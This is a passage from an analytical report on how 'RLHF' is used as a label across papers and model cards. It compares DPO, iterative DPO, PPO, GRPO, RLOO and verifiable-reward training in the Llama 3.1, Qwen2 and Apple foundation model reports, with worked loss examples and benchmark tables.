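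The DPO paper used "RLHF" to mean the procedure that DPO replaced, but also the problem that DPO solved. It claimed to "solve the standard RLHF problem", called $\pi^*$ "the optimal RLHF policy", and included a section on how well DPO can optimize "the RLHF objective". Its conclusion compared DPO with "existing RLHF algorithms, including those based on PPO", which allows for RLHF algorithms based on something else.

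The second meaning suited the people who took up DPO, because DPO was a practical way to do the job they had wanted RLHF for. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, many groups in mid-2023 were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and most openly available "aligned" models had been trained only with supervised fine-tuning. It took until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Lambert notes in the textbook that these settings included surprisingly low learning rates. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO popular.

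The title of the Interconnects essay on choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning, *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, makes sense only if RLHF is possible without reinforcement learning. Lambert, who wrote the essay, also proposed a separate name for DPO and its relatives, "direct alignment algorithms", but concedes in the lecture that it "didn't stick much".

### "Offline RLHF"

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formulates RLHF as the problem of maximizing reward under a KL penalty when the learner observes preferences but not rewards. It designs algorithms for offline, online and hybrid settings. This gave theorists another reason to use "RLHF" as the name of the problem. Under that usage, a new algorithm for solving it could also be called RLHF.

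Amazon researchers went further in February 2024, when *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) called its method an "RLHF training method" and gave the policy that DPO trains the superscript "RL" in its equations, although DPO is the only update to the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers draw 16 replies to each prompt from the supervised model and score them with a reward model. From the 120 possible pairs, they keep those with a large enough gap in score and train on them with DPO. Their "rejection sampling" discards pairs with close scores, whereas Llama 2's kept a single best reply for imitation.

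By May, Dong and colleagues were dividing "previous RLHF methods" into two categories, reinforcement learning with PPO and "direct preference learning" such as DPO. That month, in a paper subtitled "A Unified Approach to Online and Offline RLHF", Cen and colleagues described "two paradigms of RLHF", offline and online, and placed DPO in the offline one. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls DPO "the most popular offline RLHF method".

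The two papers define "offline RLHF" differently. Cen and colleagues define it only by when the comparisons are collected, so a PPO run counts as long as nobody adds new comparisons. Wang and colleagues define it as training the model directly on a fixed preference dataset with a ranking loss, which excludes PPO. They introduce it as an alternative to "RLHF", by which they mean a reward model and PPO, so readers who drop the word "offline" may confuse the two methods.

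The reversal is clearest in *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), a paper on web-browsing agents that two of DPO's inventors, Rafailov and Finn, helped to write. They had introduced DPO as free of reinforcement learning, but *Agent Q* describes its use of DPO as "offline reinforcement learning" and refers to training with PPO and similar algorithms as "classical RLHF". *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes training for research agents, likewise calls DPO "a widely used offline RL method". That phrase leaves out human feedback, and the training in *OffSeeker* would not count as RLHF even in the wide sense, because a language model scored the attempts.

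Many researchers never adopted the wider usage. *AlphaDPO* (2024) contrasts DPO with RLHF methods, which "interact online with the language model being aligned but require policy gradients". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO avoids "using reinforcement learning optimization as in RLHF". In September 2026, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* still drew the original contrast between DPO and RLHF, describing RLHF as a "two-step approach".

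Other writers sometimes count DPO as RLHF and sometimes treat the two as separate. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) lists DPO as the most widely used alternative to PPO in "recent research on RLHF", then praises its stability "compared to PPO in RLHF". Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* puts DPO alongside RLHF techniques in a "broader class of preference fine-tuning algorithms", but later treats the DPO paper as the biggest story of 2023 in "the RLHF literature".

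### Repeating DPO with fresh replies

DPO as first described trains on a fixed set of replies. As the policy moves away from the model that wrote them, the comparisons become less relevant to what it now produces. Dong and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with Anthropic's PPO training from April 2022, in which the trained policy gave its replies, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the probability that the starting model did. Small changes can multiply to a ratio this large over a long reply, for example if each of 200 tokens becomes about 13 percent more probable. But a dataset of the starting model's replies would still probably contain few like the ones the final policy prefers.

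The remedy that Dong and colleagues call "online iterative RLHF" is to run DPO several times and collect new pairs in between. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, which they fine-tuned on instructions, and a reward model that they trained on public preference datasets. One round went like this:

1. The current policy wrote eight replies to each of 20,000 prompts, half of them at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. (Another passage in the paper gives the number as 16.)
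2. The reward model scored the replies, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The researchers dropped the pair if the two replies were the same.
3. They added the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and trained the policy on all of them with DPO. The supervised model remained the reference model throughout.
4. The updated policy wrote replies to the next 20,000 prompts.

They ran three rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy to save time. Their results table lists the finished model as "Iterative RLHF" and its method as "Iterative DPO". The model they trained with DPO only once is listed as "DPO baseline". Their text counts both kinds of DPO as RLHF, but in the table only the iterative kind is labelled RLHF.

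There is some justification for that. These are the answers to the report's four questions, with a row added for the source of the replies:

| | InstructGPT | One-off DPO, as first outlined | RS-DPO | Repeated DPO in *RLHF Workflow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgements trained the policy? | A reward model's, fitted to human comparisons | People's | A reward model's | A reward model's |
| Use of the separate reward model | Supplied the reward | None | Selected pairs | Selected pairs |
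| Update | PPO | DPO | DPO | DPO |
| Source of the replies | The current policy, every 512 replies | The reference model, once | The supervised model, once | The latest policy, once per round |
| New human feedback between rounds? | Some comparisons came from PPO models; number of rounds unknown | No | No | No |

One-off DPO has no separate reward model, and its policy never learns from its own later replies. Repeated DPO restores the reward model and trains the policy on its own new replies, so it is closer to the 2022 recipe. It still differs in its loss and in how often the policy supplies new replies. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes repeated DPO as a hybrid, with online sampling between rounds and offline learning within each one. According to the survey, repeated DPO essentially becomes online DPO if each round has only one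 example. But the survey uses "RLHF" for the online methods whose performance repeated DPO is meant to approach.

Repeated DPO is also further from the recipe in how it uses human judgement. New human labels were too expensive for Dong and colleagues, so a reward model scored their policy's replies and no person did. The same was true of InstructGPT during PPO, but OpenAI had trained its reward model on contractors' comparisons of replies from closely related models. Dong and colleagues relied on datasets of other models' replies, and according to Interconnects, most of the popular preference datasets by 2024 contained ratings from a model such as GPT-4 instead of from people. The "online" in their title therefore refers to new scores from a fixed reward model, whereas in Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF" it had meant new judgements from crowdworkers.

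### Does the wider name fit?

The best argument for counting DPO as RLHF is that it pursues the same objective as PPO. Lambert writes that direct alignment algorithms "solve the same RLHF objective", and anyone who defines RLHF by that objective has no reason to exclude DPO. The two methods can also use the same data. A developer could run DPO on InstructGPT's comparisons without new labels, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version for complete rankings like the ones OpenAI collected. Dong and colleagues note that PPO could replace DPO in their loop, so their term "online iterative RLHF" refers to the loop, whichever optimizer it uses.

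But the argument that DPO counts as RLHF because it optimizes the same objective is weaker for repeated DPO, even though the procedure is closer to InstructGPT's. When a reward model picks the best and worst replies, the one with the higher score always wins. If it scores B at 2 and C at 0, the training data records only that B won, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of C approaches zero. The best policy for those scores would still give C about 5 percent of the time. Real training stops well before that limit, but the proof of equivalence no longer describes the policy that training moves toward.

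The main argument against counting DPO as RLHF is that the policy doesn't write replies during a DPO update. It only assigns probabilities to replies that are already in the dataset, whereas under PPO it writes a reply, receives a score and adjusts. PPO can therefore train on prompts for which nobody has compared any replies, as InstructGPT did with about 31,000 of them, while DPO needs a labelled pair for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their summarization experiment, where PPO used extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

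Offline reinforcement learning is an established field in which agents learn from recorded behaviour, so DPO's lack of sampling does not prove that it isn't reinforcement learning. Putta and colleagues classify DPO as offline reinforcement learning. Lambert (2024) is more doubtful in the lecture slides *Life after DPO*, which describe DPO and PPO as "very different optimizers". DPO learns directly from preferences, while PPO uses reinforcement learning's update rules. Lambert adds that the contrast is "not really online vs offline RL", but acknowledges that this point is "more muddled".

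For someone who wants to know how a developer trained a model, the difference in how DPO updates the model matters more than the objective it shares with earlier RLHF. DPO on human comparisons is RLHF in the wide sense but not the narrow one. If a developer uses "RLHF" to mean a single round of DPO, a reader who has the 2022 recipe in mind will wrongly conclude that the developer trained a separate reward model and that the policy learned from its own attempts. "Offline RLHF" is less misleading, and "DPO" is shorter and clearer than either term.

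## Llama 3, described as DPO in its paper and as RLHF on its model card

Meta's descriptions of how it trained the first two batches of its next family of models, Llama 3, do not match. The first batch, released in April 2024, had models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the announcement, *Introducing Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) listed four methods: SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. The second batch, Llama 3.1, followed on 23 July, with new versions of both sizes and a model with 405 billion parameters. The accompanying paper by Meta's Llama Team, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. But on the model card, the short description that accompanies the download, Meta wrote that the tuned versions use "supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF)".

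| Document | Models | Methods named |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 18 April 2024 | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO, DPO |
| Paper, 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B, 70B and 405B | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO |
| Model card for the July release | Llama 3.1, 8B, 70B and 405B | SFT, RLHF |

The paper uses "Llama 3" as shorthand for Llama 3.1, which makes the April and July models easy to confuse. All its results are for the July models. Meta may have used PPO in April and dropped it by July, so the announcement and the paper can both be right. The paper and the model card, however, describe the same models.

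The paper and the model card also seem to conflict on whether the models went through reinforcement learning. In the paper's introduction, the Llama Team wrote that it had chosen its three methods "as opposed to more complex reinforcement learning algorithms", citing the InstructGPT and PPO papers as examples of such algorithms. This was a change for Meta. A year earlier, Touvron and colleagues had counted rejection sampling as one of Llama 2's two reinforcement learning algorithms.

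### One of the six rounds

Like Llama 2, Llama 3.1 went through repeated rounds of training with new human feedback, six in all. The details below are for the 405-billion-parameter model. One round went like this:

1. Annotators talked to the models. At each turn they saw two replies from two different models, chose one, and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. They could then improve the chosen reply, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change.
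2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Where an annotator had improved a reply, the edited version ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.
3. For each of the annotators' prompts, the latest chat model wrote between 10 and 30 replies, and the reward model picked the best. The latest model was usually the best one from the previous round, though Meta sometimes used a model that was strongest at a particular skill.
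4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected replies, along with a large amount of other synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. It trained the resulting model further with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.
6. It averaged the parameters of models from runs with different data or settings. It did this for the reward model as well as for the models produced by SFT and DPO.

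For Llama 2, a stronger preference rating from an annotator meant a larger margin in the reward model's loss. For Llama 3, the Llama Team removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew, and used the ratings to filter the data instead. The team trained the reward model and ran DPO only on pairs where the annotator had rated the chosen reply "better" or "significantly better".

Rejection sampling can produce much of the improvement in a model's replies before DPO starts. In the blue-sky example, where the model gives the clear reply B 30 percent of the time, an accurate reward model would find at least one B among 10 samples 97 percent of the time, and almost always among 30. A model trained to imitate only those selected replies would hardly need DPO to prefer B. Real replies vary far more, and Meta's fine-tuning data included much besides selected replies, but the example shows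 why "DPO" is also an incomplete description of how Meta trained Llama 3.1. The Llama Team acknowledged a similar problem with the label "supervised fine-tuning", which it used for the fourth step "even though many of the training targets are model-generated".

The DPO step used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and differed from the original method in two ways. The first was an extra term in the loss. Leaving aside any adjustment for the length of the reply, the new loss was

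$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log \pi(\text{chosen})$$

The added term is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen reply, and it helps keep DPO from making chosen replies less likely. For example, two policies from the previous section both make B about 11 times as probable as C, but one gives B 59 percent of the time and the other only 25 percent.

| Policy | DPO loss ($\beta=0.1$) | Added term | Total |
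|---|---|---|---|
| B 59%, C 5% | 0.598 | 0.107 | 0.705 |
| B 25%, C 2.3% | 0.598 | 0.277 | 0.875 |

The added term favours the policy that gives the good reply more often.

Meta's second change was to leave the special markers that open and close each message out of the DPO loss. These markers appear in both the chosen and the rejected reply, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself at the end of a reply or stop abruptly.

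Each DPO run was offline in the sense used here, because it learned from replies that other models had already written. Meta tried to limit the mismatch between those models and the one being trained by using recent comparisons, which involved the best models from the previous rounds. Human annotators labelled new pairs in every round, whereas Dong and colleagues used a fixed reward model to label the new pairs in their repeated DPO. In that respect Meta's method was closer to Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF", although it used a different algorithm.

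### Why Meta dropped PPO

The Llama Team reported that it had explored PPO and similar algorithms, but that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. In the introduction, it added that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. It gave no scores with either statement, and did not say how large a model it tried PPO on, how carefully it tuned PPO, or whether both methods learned from the same comparisons.

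The claim about computation is plausible. At its normal numerical precision, the 405-billion-parameter model does not fit on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, so Meta ran it on 16 of them across two machines. With PPO, a model of that size would have to generate new replies after every batch, which DPO avoids. Meta still had to generate 10 to 30 replies per prompt for rejection sampling, but it could do that separately, before fine-tuning began. It more than doubled the speed of this step by managing memory more efficiently.

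The claim that DPO performed better is harder to assess. The nearest thing to public evidence is Meta's model card, which lists scores for the April models, whose training included PPO, next to those for the July models.

| Benchmark | 8B, April | 8B, July | 70B, April | 70B, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 29.1 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
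| HumanEval (programming) | 60.4 | 72.6 | 81.7 | 80.5 |

The IFEval scores rose, but the mathematics scores rose far more, even though the Llama Team singled out instruction following as the area where DPO had the advantage. Other changes between the two batches must have mattered a great deal. One candidate is Meta's use of the larger model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. Meta had also trained the April models with both DPO and PPO, so comparing the two batches does not compare one algorithm with the other.

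In its April announcement, Meta credited "PPO and DPO" together with large improvements in reasoning and coding. Meta said that a model sometimes produces the right reasoning for a hard question but fails to select it, and that training on preference rankings teaches it to do so. That explanation applies to any method that learns from rankings, so it doesn't help to separate PPO from DPO. Meta did not explain which algorithm came first in the April models' training, or how much each contributed.

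### How much of the feedback was human

Human comparisons trained the reward model and supplied the pairs for DPO. The Llama Team reported millions of human instructions and judgements, but also wrote that most of the training data came from models. According to the model card, the fine-tuning data included more than 25 million synthetic examples.

The comparisons were also concentrated in general conversation, whereas the fine-tuning data was more evenly spread:

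| Type of data | Share of human comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | None listed | 8.1% |
| Long documents | None listed | 0.1% |

Much of the checking for code was automatic. Meta found that training the largest model on its own unfiltered output did not help and could even make it worse. Meta therefore had software check Llama 3's solutions to programming problems for errors and run them against tests that the model had also written. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Only conversations that passed every check went into the dataset of about a million examples.

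Rejection-sampled code was harder to test because it often mixed code with explanation. Meta used an earlier version of Llama 3 to score each reply, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only replies that earned both. This removed too many hard problems and initially lowered benchmark scores, so Meta revised some answers to the hardest problems until they passed. For mathematics, Meta kept solutions that reached the right answer and used additional reward models to filter out those with faulty steps.

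In each of these cases, the automatic judgement determined which examples the model would imitate. It was not used as a reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm, so this part of the training was neither RLHF nor RLVR as defined here, although the checks resemble those used in RLVR.

For tool use, annotators compared individual messages, such as a call to a search engine, and could rewrite one if both had major problems. Meta skipped rejection sampling for this data because it brought no gains on the tool benchmarks. In its unreleased experiments with images, Meta also created some preference pairs without human comparisons. A language model inserted mistakes into good answers, for example by changing an object or a calculation, and Meta used the altered version as the rejected reply.

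Some of the style that users might attribute to human preferences came from simple filtering. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data. It used rules to remove or alter these examples and limited how many contained phrases like "I'm sorry". It also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and had existing safety examples rewritten to match.

### Whether "RLHF" is accurate

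The Llama Team called the process "aligning the model with human feedback" and cited both the InstructGPT and DPO papers. Elsewhere it used "alignment with human feedback" and cited a survey of RLHF by Kaufmann and colleagues. Neither phrase includes the words "reinforcement learning", so both cover DPO as well as PPO.

These are the answers to the four questions for each batch, next to what a reader could learn from the card's description of the method:

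| | April models | July models | Card's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the outputs? | People ranked replies; other judges unknown | People for DPO; people, models and programs for the SFT data | People, from the words "human feedback" |
| Use of the reward model | Not described | Selected replies and rated data quality | Unknown |
| Update | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, in an unknown order | SFT on data that included selected replies, then DPO | SFT and "RLHF" |
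| New feedback between rounds? | Unknown | Yes, over six rounds | Unknown |

The model card's label "RLHF" is accurate in the wide sense of the term, because human judgements of the models' outputs shaped the training. The label is also defensible if RLHF is defined by the objective that DPO shares with PPO. It is wrong in the narrow sense, because the reward model never supplied a reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Meta presented its methods as alternatives to reinforcement learning.

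Meta most likely reused the phrase from the Llama 2 card, where it was accurate even in the narrow sense. Nothing suggests that Meta tried to hide the change, which it explained in detail in the paper. But the card is much shorter and easier to find, and someone who relied on it to sort models by training method could put Llama 3.1 with the PPO models. This mistake would be especially natural for a reader of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, which contrasts DPO with the reinforcement learning used in RLHF.

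### Copies of the card

Other companies that distribute Llama 3.1 have repeated Meta's description. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the 8-billion-parameter model makes clear that NVIDIA did not develop the model. The entry repeats Meta's sentence about RLHF word for word, even though someone edited the text on safety, changing Meta's "we" to "Meta" in many places.

Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B*, a catalogue page last updated in December 2025, contains the sentence twice, once under technical specifications and again under model architecture. The page is for the base model, which had no such training. This shows in the sample output, where the model continues the words "I believe the meaning of life is" with what reads like a dating profile. The sentence specifies "the tuned versions", but a hurried reader could easily apply it to the base model.

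Someone searching for how Meta trained Llama 3.1 could therefore find the same answer from three companies, all based on one sentence by Meta. If Meta corrected that sentence on the original card, the copies might not change. Both catalogues still list a score of 41.7 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, for the tuned 70-billion-parameter model, while the card and the paper give 46.7.

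## Other methods under an RLHF heading in the Qwen2 and Apple reports

In July 2024, the same month Meta presented DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, Alibaba's Qwen Team and Apple published detailed reports on their own training. The Qwen Team put DPO under the heading "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". Apple used the same heading for a mixture of rejection sampling, DPO, a variant of DPO and online reinforcement learning. A year later, Apple also used "RLHF" for training in which a program, rather than a person, checks the answers to maths problems.

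### Qwen2's two stages of DPO

Qwen2 is a family of downloadable models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised fine-tuning on more than 500,000 examples, then an RLHF stage with offline and online parts. In the offline part, the policy trained with DPO on a preference dataset compiled beforehand. In the online part, the current policy generated several replies to a prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and the policy trained on such pairs with DPO before generating the next set. Dong and colleagues had called nearly the same procedure "online iterative RLHF" in May.

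Yang and colleagues write that the pairs "are used for DPO in each episode", but they don't give the length of an episode or the number of replies per prompt. The policy may have supplied new replies every few hundred prompts, as in InstructGPT, or much less often. They used a special optimizer to limit the alignment tax, which OpenAI had tried to limit with its pretraining term.

Raschka, who writes books on machine learning, reviewed the Qwen2 report soon after it came out and remarked that the team "interestingly" referred to DPO as RLHF. He described DPO as the popular and easier alternative to methods "such as RLHF with PPO". The Qwen2 report is more specific in its introduction, which names DPO and describes it as "learning from human feedback", leaving out the word "reinforcement".

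Raschka added that people often call the online part "rejection sampling", but this report doesn't use the term for it because the policy learned from both the best and worst replies.

The "human feedback" in the heading is also only partly accurate. Yang and colleagues wanted "minimal human annotation", and they built their preference data in several ways:

| Type of data | What decided which reply was better |
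|---|---|
| General instructions | People ranked replies from Qwen models of several sizes |
| Maths and similar problems | Whether the reasoning reached the correct answer |
| Programming | Whether the code passed tests that a model had also written |
| Instructions with a constraint, such as a length limit | A short checking program that a model had written |
| Safety and values | Whether the reply followed a set of written principles or departed from them |

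Only the first row requires a person to compare replies. DPO on those rankings is RLHF in the wide sense, but DPO on a correct and an incorrect maths solution is not, because a check against the known answer produced the preference. The last row is closer to the AI feedback that Anthropic had called RLAIF. Yang and colleagues do not give the share of each type, so it is unclear how much of Qwen2's "RLHF" used human judgements.

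### "Human feedback" leaves the headings

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024) uses the headings "Offline Reinforcement Learning" and "Online Reinforcement Learning" for the corresponding stages. The term "RLHF" appears in the introduction, in a general account of how language models had advanced, with a citation to the InstructGPT paper.

The offline stage again used DPO. The supervised model answered new questions in maths, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. Replies that passed the team's checks, such as matching a known answer or running correctly, became the preferred examples, and those that failed became the rejected ones. People and automated systems reviewed the results, and the team trained the policy for one pass over about 150,000 pairs. The team chose this method for tasks that have a right answer but are hard to judge with a reward model.

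For the online stage, the team trained a reward model on comparisons that people and automated systems had labelled by criteria such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. The team then trained the policy against that reward model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Qwen2.5's online stage is therefore closer to the 2022 recipe than anything in Qwen2's RLHF section. It used a reward model trained partly on human comparisons to score the policy's replies, and trained the policy on those scored replies. Yet the Qwen Team dropped "human feedback" from the heading when it made this change, so a reader going by the headings would wrongly group Qwen2, rather than Qwen2.5, with InstructGPT.

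The tuned 72-billion-parameter model's scores rose sharply between the two versions, from 69.0 to 83.1 on MATH and from 48.1 to 81.2 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. These gains are weak evidence about the effect of switching to GRPO, because the team also increased the pretraining data from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens and doubled the number of supervised examples over the same period. The Qwen Team also found that a reward model's score on standard tests did not reliably predict the quality of a policy trained against it, so readers can learn only a little about a policy from its reward model's published scores.

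The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a section called "Reasoning RL", which describes training on questions paired with verifiers that check the answers. The team picked the hardest questions the model could still learn from. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a study of reasoning models, lists a second reinforcement learning stage, "general RL", which came after the team combined the model's thinking and non-thinking modes. Neither stage's name mentions human feedback. "Reasoning RL" suggests tasks with checkable answers, but "general RL" doesn't indicate who or what judged the replies.

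### Comparing several replies to one prompt

GRPO and the algorithm Apple uses, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), differ from PPO mainly in how they estimate whether a reply was better than expected. They compare the rewards of several replies to the same prompt instead of using PPO's value model. This requires the policy to generate more replies per prompt, and the Qwen Team used eight.

RLOO, which *Back to Basics* proposed for language models, compares each reply with the average of the others. With $K$ replies whose rewards are $R_1,\dots,R_K$, the advantage of reply $i$ is

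$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar{R}$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{s}$$

Suppose the policy answers the blue-sky question four times, giving the vague reply A twice, the clear reply B once and the irrelevant reply C once. For the PPO column, suppose as before that the value model predicts the policy's average reward of 1.1.

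| Reply | Score | Advantage in PPO | Advantage in RLOO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (twice) | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | −1.1 | −1.33 | −1.41 |

All three algorithms make B more probable and C less so. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply RLOO's advantages by ten but leave GRPO's unchanged. If every reply in a group got the same score, both methods would give each reply an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from that group. For that reason, the GRPO runs in *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) skip steps in which every group is tied. The Qwen Team prioritized prompts whose replies varied most in score.

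Neither formula depends on where the reward comes from. In the *RePO* (2025) experiments, a program scores a maths solution 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains on those scores. If one of eight solutions is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, each correct one gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO therefore gives a correct solution a larger advantage when fewer of the eight are correct.

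RLHF in the narrow sense allows any reinforcement learning algorithm, so a method that replaces PPO with GRPO or RLOO still qualifies. It would not meet the stricter definition of Chen and Lee, who named PPO as a component. Replacing the reward model with an answer check is a bigger change, because it removes the human judgements, but it leaves the algorithm unchanged. A developer can make that change, or mix the two kinds of reward, without altering the rest of the training code. This probably helps to explain why Apple put answer checks under an RLHF heading.

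### Apple's committee of models

Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describe two models behind the AI features on Apple's devices: one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device, and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Their RLHF section describes repeated rounds built around a "model committee":

1. Apple gathered its most promising recent models, which it had trained in different ways: supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO or its variant identity preference optimization (IPO), and online reinforcement learning. It added the best models from earlier rounds.
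2. People compared pairs of replies from the committee.
3. Apple updated the reward model with the new comparisons.
4. It trained a new set of models with the same range of methods, and these joined the next committee.

Apple also had every model in the committee answer the same prompts several times, used the reward model to pick the best reply to each, and trained models to imitate those replies. The on-device model was trained on more than a million of them, so it imitated selected answers from other models, as Meta's smaller Llama 2 models did in the early rounds.

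Apple kept several methods because they seemed to be good at different things. Methods that learn from bad examples as well as good ones, such as DPO and online reinforcement learning, improved reasoning skills like maths more, while rejection sampling did more for writing and following instructions. If that holds generally, a reader would want to know which method a developer used, but the term "RLHF" covers all of them and so doesn't identify it. Apple gives no figures with this observation, so the size of the difference is unknown.

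The annotators also rated how much better the preferred reply was. Meta had used such ratings in Llama 2 to set a margin. Apple turned them into target probabilities: 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". Apple's loss has the same form as the one Anthropic used for an AI judge's probabilities. For a target probability $p$, it is lowest when the gap between the two replies' scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 for the four ratings. Meta's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Apple reported that its version worked better.

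Apple's online algorithm maximized the same KL-penalized reward as InstructGPT. It used the leave-one-out advantage and treated the whole reply as one action, whereas OpenAI's implementation of PPO treated each token as a separate action. It replaced PPO's clipping with a second KL penalty, which discouraged the policy from moving away from the version that generated the current batch. Apple called the combination MDLOO, for "mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation". Apple found MDLOO more effective than PPO "in our setting", but again gave no scores for the comparison.

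Apple used "RLHF" inconsistently within this report. In one passage, it called the whole committee procedure, including rejection sampling and DPO, an "iterative RLHF framework". In another, it listed "online RLHF" with DPO and IPO as separate algorithms, so the term there means only the reinforcement learning part. Raschka concluded that Apple had not made "a simple choice between RLHF and DPO", treating the two as alternatives even though Apple had included DPO in its RLHF framework.

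### Answer checks in Apple's RLHF stage

In 2024, Apple used automatic checks mainly to prepare data for supervised fine-tuning. It compared maths solutions with known answers, ran code against tests, and trained on what passed. The following year it made answer checks part of RLHF itself. Apple (2025), in its next technical report on these models, named RLOO as its "main RLHF algorithm" and listed four kinds of prompt for the RLHF stage:

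| Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Text, in several languages | Reward model |
| Text with images | Reward model |
| Mathematics | Rule-based check of the answer |
| Science and mathematics reasoning with images | Rule-based check of the answer |

The first two kinds of prompt were meant to improve general qualities such as helpfulness, and the other two to improve mathematical and visual reasoning. Apple trained the reward model on preference data and separate grades for individual replies. Human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent of the preference data samples Apple examined, usually because the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. Maths problems with known answers largely avoid such disagreements, but checking only the answer can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right number. In 2024 Apple had observed that correct answers often came with correct steps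 on problems that need less reasoning, but it is unclear whether the same holds for harder problems.

Apple rebuilt its software to handle this mixture of rewards. One group of machines wrote replies and calculated their rewards, while another updated the policy from the stored results. The first group loaded each new version of the policy when it was ready, so neither group had to wait for the other. Some replies came from a slightly outdated policy, but the training was still online in the sense used here. According to Apple, the new system performed about as well as an older one that alternated between writing and updating, with 37.5 percent fewer devices and 75 percent less computing time. The new system could also take rewards from running code or from a language model acting as judge, although neither is among the four rewards in the recipe.

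In human evaluations, the models after RLHF beat the supervised models by 16 wins to 9 losses, or 64 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. This reported gain is for the whole RLHF stage, so it does not show how much the answer checks contributed.

Apple reports more detailed results for a new way of choosing text prompts, which favoured prompts where the preference labels agreed with other predicted measures of quality. Compared with the previous set of text prompts, the new set improved results by 4 percent on Arena-Hard, 7 percent on GPQA and 5 percent on Math500, a set of maths problems. It also raised human graders' overall satisfaction by 1.3 to 2.0 percent. The rewards for these text prompts came from the reward model, so even the maths gain is evidence for better-chosen prompts, not for answer checks or RLHF in general.

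### RLVR as a separate name

The second kind of reward in this stage already had its own name when Apple described the stage. In November 2024, Lambert and the other developers of Tülu 3 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. Others adopted the name, and the bibliography of *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) lists one paper with "verifiable rewards" in its title and others with "RLHF" or "human feedback" in theirs.

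By that terminology, Apple's RLHF stage combined two methods. On general prompts it used RLHF in the narrow sense, with RLOO as the algorithm. On maths and science prompts it used RLVR. This was not RLHF even in the wide sense, because no person judged the policy's replies. People may well have written some of the reference answers, but that does not count as judging replies, just as writing the demonstrations for text-davinci-002 does not.

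Apple had a practical reason to use one name, since the same algorithm updated the same policy in a single stage, and human preferences supplied the reward for two of the four kinds of prompt. In 2022, when Anthropic trained a preference model on both human and AI comparisons, it chose a new name that referred to the AI feedback. Apple kept the name RLHF and listed the rewards under that heading. The list makes the training clear, but a reader who saw only the heading would think that human preferences shaped how the model does mathematics.

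These are the answers to the four questions for each report that gives enough detail:

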